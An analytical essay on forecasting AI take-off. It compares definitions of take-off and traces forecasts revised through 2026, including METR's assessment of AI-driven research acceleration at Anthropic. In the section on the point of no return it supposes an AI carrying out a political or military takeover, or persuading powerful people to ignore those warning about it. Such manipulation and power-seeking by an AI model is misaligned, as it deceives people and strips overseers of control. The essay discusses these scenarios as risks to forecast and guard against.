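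The name also makes it easy to miss that a gradual take-off brings human-level AI sooner, other things being equal. Suppose researchers need 100 units of progress to reach human-level AI and make 10 a year without help. If AI doesn't help them until it reaches human level, they take ten years. If its help instead grows steadily, so that research is twice as fast by 25 units, three times as fast by 50 and five times as fast by 100, they take about four years.

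### Will weaker versions come first?

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually because most technologies do. If engineers will be able to build a machine that does something well next year, they can usually build a slightly worse one sooner, because most machines combine many small innovations and work tolerably without some of them. Armies used early firearms even though they fired more slowly than crossbows and were much less accurate. Christiano argues that firms will build and sell weaker versions of AI because AI is worth so much money. So before AI can make the world economy grow by 100% a year, he expects AI that makes it grow by 50%, probably years earlier.

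Yudkowsky thought AI was a special case because it can improve the process that produces it. When that happens, he argued, progress should either run out quickly or explode. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. He also pointed out that only people build rockets, though by his figure they share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees. This suggests that a small change to a brain can enormously increase its abilities.

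The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because natural selection was not selecting for the ability to build rockets and so could leave large, easy gains in that ability untouched for millions of years. Companies trying to make AI more capable have a strong incentive to take such gains as soon as they can. Yudkowsky could answer that companies also miss gains nobody has thought of. The Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in quick succession, but few other people were working on powered flight, whereas many are working on AI. Nuclear weapons are a better example for his case, because no amount of money will produce a weak chain reaction from half the necessary parts.

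The comparison with a chain reaction can be made exact. Suppose each improvement to AI leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is less than 1, a single human idea produces

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements in total. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 the total has no limit. So there is a threshold, as Yudkowsky says, but developers would see their ideas going twice as far and then ten times as far before they reached it. Enrico Fermi's team relied on this kind of warning in Chicago in 1942. As they added layers of graphite and uranium to the first nuclear reactor, the neutron count climbed, and they could calculate in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself.

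Forecasters still disagree about how fast k will rise. If it takes five years to go from 0.5 to 1, the world will have plenty of the weaker AI that Christiano expects. If it takes a week, hardly anyone outside the laboratory will notice the change before k reaches the threshold, even though k will have passed through every value in between.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed and found one in competition mathematics. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Because Yudkowsky had thought this outcome twice as likely, someone who had found the two views equally plausible should now favour his by two to one. That shift is modest, and it assumes that a forecast about one contest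 fairly represents each man's theory.

### Four definitions applied to one history

Bostrom sorted take-offs by how long they last. In Kokotajlo's summary of the scheme for AI Impacts, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories leave out take-offs that last a few weeks. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take-off begins when AI reaches roughly human level and ends when it is far beyond that level.

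Tom Davidson, who studied take-off for the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a different interval in 2023. It runs from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. This interval is usually longer because it starts earlier. Its length also depends heavily on the last few tasks. If AI went from 20% to 99% in a year and then took another decade to reach 100%, Davidson's take-off would last eleven years, even though most of the change came in the first year.

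The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures take-off as the time between two milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is superintelligence, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first milestone is hard to observe because companies can have both engineers and AI, and so never have to choose between them.

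Christiano defines take-off by the growth of world output. Take-off is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise.

Suppose AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in January 2027, counts as an Automated Coder in January 2028, can do every cognitive task as well as people in January 2030, and is superintelligent that July. World output responds late, growing by 3% in 2029, 5% in 2030, 10% in 2031 and 30% in 2032, then doubling in 2033.

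| Definition | Take-off begins | Take-off ends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | January 2030 | July 2030 | Six months, "moderate" |
| Davidson | January 2027 | January 2030 | Three years |
| AI Futures Project | January 2028 | July 2030 | Two and a half years |
| Christiano | – | – | "Fast", since output grew only 55% in the four years before 2033 |

Everyone in this example agrees about every event, but Bostrom's take-off begins on the day Davidson's ends, and the comparison in Christiano's test comes after the other three take-offs are over.

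### The four-year doubling

To double in four years, output has to grow by an average of 19% a year. Growth that falls just short of this can look almost the same as growth that reaches it. Growth of 5, 10, 20 and 40%, followed by a year of 100%, multiplies output by 1.94 in the first four years, so the take-off counts as fast. If growth in the first year is 9% instead of 5%, output is multiplied by 2.01 over the four years and the take-off counts as slow. World output at the end of the four years differs by less than 4% between the two cases, and later revisions to the statistics could easily erase that difference.

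Any exact threshold has this drawback, but it matters more if the likely outcomes lie near the threshold. In a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano raised his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to between 40 and 50%, and added that almost all of this came from scenarios close to the threshold. He gave less than 10% to the kind of sudden leap that most people imagine when they hear "fast".

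Kokotajlo tested the definition on economic history by asking whether output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Using estimates mostly from DeLong, he found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, and the estimates show no earlier doubling within 24,000. At the pace recorded just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

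The second case coincides with the beginning of farming. But both cases depend on the ancient figures that Garfinkel criticized, and estimates thousands of years apart can't show how growth was spread between them. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third case, because output doubled during them but hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200 years. They don't qualify because an earlier doubling was quick enough.

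The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. By Christiano's test it was a slow take-off, because each doubling of world output took at least a quarter as long as the one before. A "slow" take-off could therefore change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but in a few years instead of a few generations.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily and still barely affect output until just before it transforms the economy. The paper divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. At first the AI part is so small that even rapid growth in it doesn't show in the total.

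The reply works through the simplest version, in which AI can replace people completely and total output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose human output h grows by 3% a year and AI output a is multiplied by g each year. Total output first doubles within a single year when ga + 1.03h = 2(a + h), so a = 0.97h/(g − 2). From this one can calculate the total four years earlier.

| AI output multiplied each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling begins | Total output compared with four years earlier | Verdict |
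|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 3.5 | 65% | 1.8 times | Fast |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7 times | Fast |

AI output grows at a constant rate in every row, with no jump or kink. The verdict changes when that rate reaches about 3.2, so the objection holds only for AI whose output grows faster than that.

The real economy is more complicated. People and AI may be worth more together than apart, so AI would raise output earlier and the take-off would be slower. The need to build chips and run large experiments would also slow it down. But companies might use most of their AI systems for AI research, where the equivalent of a few million workers could speed up progress long before AI mattered much to the wider economy. The reply concludes that take-off will probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how one values AI research.

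Under this test, a take-off in the near future would almost certainly count as fast, however smoothly AI improves. World output has been growing by about 3% a year. If a one-year doubling began in January 2029, the preceding four years would include 2025 and 2026, so output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 for the take-off to count as slow.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo objects to the test because output may be the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about when people pass the point of no return. He argues that more capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, each after its own delay, and that the growth would not necessarily come first.

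He gives several reasons why faster economic growth might come second. Speeding up growth across the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years even with excellent AI. A political or military takeover might need less time and less computing power. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford one as its chief strategist. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that output hardly rose while the balance of power changed. An AI might not have to seize control if it could persuade powerful people to ignore those who were warning about it.

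Kokotajlo supported this with the history of European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but on his figures world output only then began to grow unusually fast. Anyone relying on world output for a warning would have received it after these conquests.

One reply to Kokotajlo was that he had chosen too broad a measure. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the first rate was remarkable by ancient standards, since a population growing that fast for 6,000 years would multiply more than 4,000 times. Anyone watching the countries that were about to expand could have noticed this unusual growth earlier. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries was a better measure and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

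His argument is still a good reason not to wait for world output to double before worrying about AI. It doesn't show that the point of no return will come first, and he accepts that it might come years afterwards. The point of no return is also much harder to date than a doubling of output, because a historian who said that people lost control in a certain month would have to know what they could have achieved by trying something else the month after.

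Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return from several other milestones, including when humans are out of the loop in AI research, when the first large effects on the physical world occur, and when AI is visibly in charge. A forecast that gives a year without naming the milestone could be about any of them.

### How wording moves a date

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

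These descriptions are close to equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the occupation milestone should come first. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later.

Different people answered the two questions, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves. The questions also differed in more than their definitions. People asked about occupations first considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more remote than the phrase "every task" did. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey can't show how much each difference mattered.

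The answers are three years old and are weak evidence of what researchers expect now. They are still useful evidence of how wording affects forecasts, particularly alongside the previous year's survey, which used the same two questions and produced dates of 2060 and 2164. The first date moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That shift was much smaller than the gap between the dates produced by the two wordings.

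### How evidence moves a date

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how far dates can move when the definition stays the same. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027.

The forecasters' most likely single year was 2027, but their medians (the dates by which they thought an event as likely as not) were later. *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028. Many readers took the forecasters to expect superintelligence by the end of 2027, but the most likely year can easily differ from the median. If someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

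In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column for a Japanese technology site, Isshiki (一色, 2026) reports the model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, but the group's own explanation is the better guide to why its dates moved.

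In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the group's scenario with what had happened and found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the take-off they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. By the same calculation, the take-off would then run from around August 2027 to around December 2028, ending about half a year earlier than the February figure implied.

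From spring 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians still differed by two years, although they used the same definition and largely the same evidence. An August update made only small changes.

In November METR estimated that AI was already making research at Anthropic considerably faster. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given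 it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Forecast made | Whose | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario | Coding automated, then superintelligence | 2027 |
| December 2025 | Group's model | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Group's model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
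| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Whole group | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

Only some of these rows are comparable. The 2034 date is for superintelligence and the latest one is for a machine that can take over AI research, so the table cannot be read as a single forecast moving from 2027 to 2034 and back. The first row gives a most likely year, while several others give medians. The best comparisons are the spring changes, in which the same people moved their dates for the same milestone by about a year and a half.

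Forecasts ought to change with new evidence, and these dates have moved both earlier and later. It would be more worrying if they always moved in the same direction, because then the forecasters could have predicted the next revision and should have made it already. But one estimate from one company can move a date by a year or so, and the next could move it back. Lifland and colleagues wrote their November update in a hurry and said that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

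Their reasoning also depends on which variable they compare with the scenario. Measurable progress was still behind *AI 2027* in July, but in November they calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of it.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual take-off, now gives one of the most alarming forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This doesn't mean he now accepts Yudkowsky's view of how AI develops, since gradual progress can still reach a dangerous level next year. Christiano had argued that weaker systems would come before very powerful AI, and those systems now exist.

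Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has gone a little too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He says humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027 but thinks this is unlikely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became good, because in both a persistent and knowledgeable system can find many gains that people have overlooked.

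The sceptics doubt that k in the chain reaction will stay above 1, and they rely on different evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI, in which the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they calculate that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

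Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that derive dates directly from benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence against a take-off, since AI that still fails at many long tasks could speed up research a great deal if people can give it enough short ones.

Forecasts with very different dates may also concern different events. Suppose someone's median date for full automation is 2040. That is more than a decade after the AI Futures Project's date for a machine that can replace AI researchers, but full automation is a much more demanding milestone. The same person could also think there was a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which the median alone would not show.

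## Looking for a break in the pace of AI progress

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in November because of one estimate that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate implies a trend break of the kind economists look for in English wages. But the data after the supposed break cover only a year, and the change may still be under way.

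### Two measures of progress

No single test can track AI for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. For its mathematics tests, the formula in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

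1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With 2 more units of ability the chance is 88%, and with 4 more it is 98%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results.

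The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. "Twice as fast" therefore means only twice as many points a year, and progress that looks steady on this scale would appear to accelerate on one that stretched the gaps between strong models.

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. One of the measure's main authors warned in a January note from METR (2026) that people often misread it. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long the AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The author also thought many people overstated how precise the figures are.

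The horizons below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between GPT-4 and o1 the horizon doubled about every 6.3 months, and between o1 and GPT-5 about every 3.7 months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it seems to have doubled every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and METR had few left that could set an upper limit. The doubling time after GPT-5 would be eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. So progress seems to have been faster in 2025 than in 2023, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 is too imprecise to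 show whether it sped up again after GPT-5.

A steady rise in the ECI corresponds roughly to a constant doubling time for the horizon. If the ECI starts to rise twice as fast, the doubling time should halve.

### The faster trend from 2024

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted then that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, its estimate of recent growth rose to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. That is a doubling every 3.6 months. On a logarithmic chart, the new line is 1.9 times as steep as the old one, although some of the difference may come from the new tasks.

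Epoch's test, from April 2026, is more thorough. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The first was a straight line, the second allowed a single break, and the third consisted of separate lines for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. The other five were smooth, accelerating curves, including a hyperbola.

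Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, not by how closely they fitted past data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the procedure.

The choice of models could also affect the answer. If companies start to release models more often, for example, the extra points can look like faster progress. Epoch therefore prepared four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two had a value for every day instead of every release. Epoch also checked whether dropping any one model, or any tenth of the daily values, would change which curve did best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

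On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two separate lines fit the data best overall, and reasoning models showed both a jump in level and progress two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. Companies may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions, or the data may cover too short a period to reveal a break, since they include only about a year from before reasoning models.

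This is good evidence that progress accelerated but weaker evidence of when. The two lines group models by type instead of by time, and companies kept releasing both types for a while. On any single measure, several of the smooth curves also did well, and a smooth curve has no break that could be dated. Epoch places the change around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, when companies were also giving models more computing time per answer and relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers).

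### What people could tell in the spring of 2026

By spring, the question was whether a further acceleration had begun. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined several measures, including the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Neither of the main companies had to speed up its growth to produce the apparent acceleration in those figures. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast once it earned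 most of the revenue, which nobody could know yet.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model than its earlier Opus series. Anthropic tracks its progress on its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes private tests. By its calculation, its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead. But Opus 4.7, which came out slightly later, was only 1 point above it. If Anthropic's pace had doubled the previous October, a model in April should have been about 7 points above the old line, which is close to Mythos Preview's result but not Opus 4.7's.

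Anthropic also said that the advances behind Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance, and that it had interviewed the people involved to make sure. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, pointed out that this claim covers only how the model was developed. If Mythos itself sped up Anthropic's research, the effect would take another few months to appear.

### METR's study of Anthropic

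From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what METR could see, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, the amount of code staff wrote, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees.

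The main published result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 calculated from test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3, a wider range that reflects its judgement about progress itself.

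Three of the models were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. Including them changed the result. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released Haiku 5.5, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. If the pace had stepped up once in October 2025 and then stayed constant, adding newer models should on average have left the estimate unchanged. The increase is weak evidence that the pace is still rising, but the intervals are so wide that it could easily be chance.

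METR is confident that Anthropic's use of computing power for training did not start growing faster, so faster growth there cannot explain the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9.

The public evidence for that share is mostly indirect. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, notes that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. She also reports that early in the year Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. In informal polls, staff gave a much higher estimate of the benefit, saying the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, since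 staff had put little effort into them and a company does not speed up twelvefold just because each employee does.

Code output is harder to dismiss but also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

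METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the change in late 2025. Those causes may have bent the line in October 2025, with AI becoming the main reason for its new slope only later. The date of the break is therefore not necessarily the date when recursive self-improvement began.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and its team did not fully agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it free use of their models.

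Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the exact causes would show other developers how to go faster and worsen the risks. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

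### A jump or a kink?

The philosopher Toby Ord read the same test scores differently. As Rodriguez explains, Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After he allowed for that gain, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A year of scores cannot easily settle this. Suppose a company's best score had been rising by 1 point a month and stood at 100 in October 2025. In one scenario, the rate then doubles to 2 points a month. In another, the rate stays at 1 point a month for six months, then a larger model adds 8 points at once and the rate rises to 1.4 points a month.

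| Months after October 2025 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink only | 100 | 104 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 136 | 148 |
| Jump and smaller kink | 100 | 102 | 114 | 118.2 | 122.4 | 130.8 | 139.2 |

If the company releases models in months 0, 2, 6, 9 and 12, the two versions never differ by more than 2 points in the first year. If scores are typically wrong by 2 points, five models are not enough to tell the versions apart.

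More time would help. The gap reaches 4 points, twice the typical error, in month 16 (February 2027), and almost 9 points by month 24. But waiting helps only if no other unusually large training run adds a jump in the meantime.

Unreleased internal models from before the jump could be more useful evidence about the break than the next few new models. A model finished in month 5, for example, would score 110 in the first version and 105 in the second, a bigger difference than at any of the five releases.

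The date of a kink is also uncertain, even if there was no jump. If the old rate of 1 point a month had continued until January 2026 and then risen to 2.33, the scores would still be within 2 points of the top row at every release in the first year. The company could say that its progress sped up in the autumn or winter, but not in which month.

The real scores allow similar disagreements. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. Ord estimated 1.4 and METR 1.9 from essentially the same scores.

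The post also tried leaving out the Mythos models, which is a good test because a jump caused by size should not affect smaller models. Recent scores still rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. Size therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the smaller models may have improved partly by learning from the outputs of Mythos, and this effect would fade as they caught up with it. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently.

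METR's finding about computing power does not fully answer Ord, because computing power can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in lumps. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a better reply. He said that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, and that they were just the main evidence it was allowed to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give its estimate more weight than the graph alone would justify, but outsiders cannot judge how much more.

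Ord's reading still includes a kink as well as a jump. In that reading, Anthropic now progresses 1.4 times as fast as before, so it does in a year what would have taken almost seventeen months at the old rate. METR and Ord disagree mainly about how much of the past year's gain will continue.

### Did Anthropic only catch up?

AI progress can speed up at one company without speeding up across the field. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models show no such change that year. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024. If both accelerations had been field-wide, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

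On this reading, OpenAI learned to train reasoning models on a large scale in 2024, and Anthropic did so a year later. AI assistance would then not be needed to explain the second break, because nobody thinks it caused the first, when coding agents were much weaker. The argument fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It is less able to explain why the pace would still be rising a year later, if it is.

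Naam had made a related point in April. By his calculation, Mythos broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because Claude models had gone from scoring well below OpenAI's to slightly above them. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted that this comparison meant much. Mowshowitz thought it meaningful but preferred to compare Claude with earlier Claude models, which probably share its strengths and weaknesses.

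Those strengths and weaknesses may have changed, however. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that Claude models had long done worse in mathematics than their overall scores would suggest, but that the gap might be narrowing. Fixing an old weakness raises a company's score on a general index, but only once. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. It adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the year since look faster by comparison.

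According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. His test is useful because it does not depend on the redacted evidence. But nostalgebraist also sees a break in Anthropic's public scores, so confirming the break does not reveal its cause. Anthropic's next few models may provide better evidence. If the company has been catching up, its progress should slow once it is in front, unless something else is now driving it.

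### Tests and real work

All these estimates depend on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch warned in April that the measures showing faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can most easily train models by trial and error. Companies could have doubled their rate of progress on such tasks without doubling it on work that is hard to grade.

Naam's figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google suggest this has happened. But his criticism uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. He and METR could therefore both be right, since he describes ordinary work at two companies and METR describes test scores at a third.

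The tests can also miss progress, as mathematics tests did when AI began to solve famous open problems. METR adds that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. The measures can therefore err in either direction, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the skills most relevant to AI research were both improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 was an early sign of this difficulty in measurement. During a fast transition, capabilities can exceed what the tests can measure just when people most need to date the transition.

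### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold in advance, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It planned to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely by then.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this point, because progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR ran the calculation on the company's private data and got 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

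The data available in August could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the line of 2. Taken literally, the figure of 1.97 supports Anthropic, but its difference from 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since METR's later estimate of 1.9 had an interval more than one point wide.

"Two years of progress in one" could describe either the current pace or a whole year's results. If Anthropic's pace had doubled at the start of October 2025, the company would have met the threshold immediately on the first reading. On the second, it would have needed until October 2026 to complete a year at the new pace, and by mid-July 2026 its progress over the previous twelve months would have been only 1.8 times the old rate.

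The threshold also refers to progress due to AI, which may be less than total progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed at a company whose pace has doubled, AI alone has raised the pace only 1.8-fold. The total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since announced in the filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the line, citing both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications. The announcement does not establish when the crossing happened, and it is partly a forecast because it relies partly on models still to come. A threshold that the company set for itself, using its own data, went from uncrossed to crossed within about three months, most likely because both the technology and the company's reading of its data had changed.

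### Research and the wider economy

Even a confirmed break in the pace of AI progress at Anthropic would not date an economic transition. British cotton boomed decades before average incomes grew much faster, and AI research could speed up long before its products change the national accounts. Dating a singularity defined by economic growth requires finding a break in a different series, such as productivity, which would rise if people used AI to produce more with the same labour and capital.
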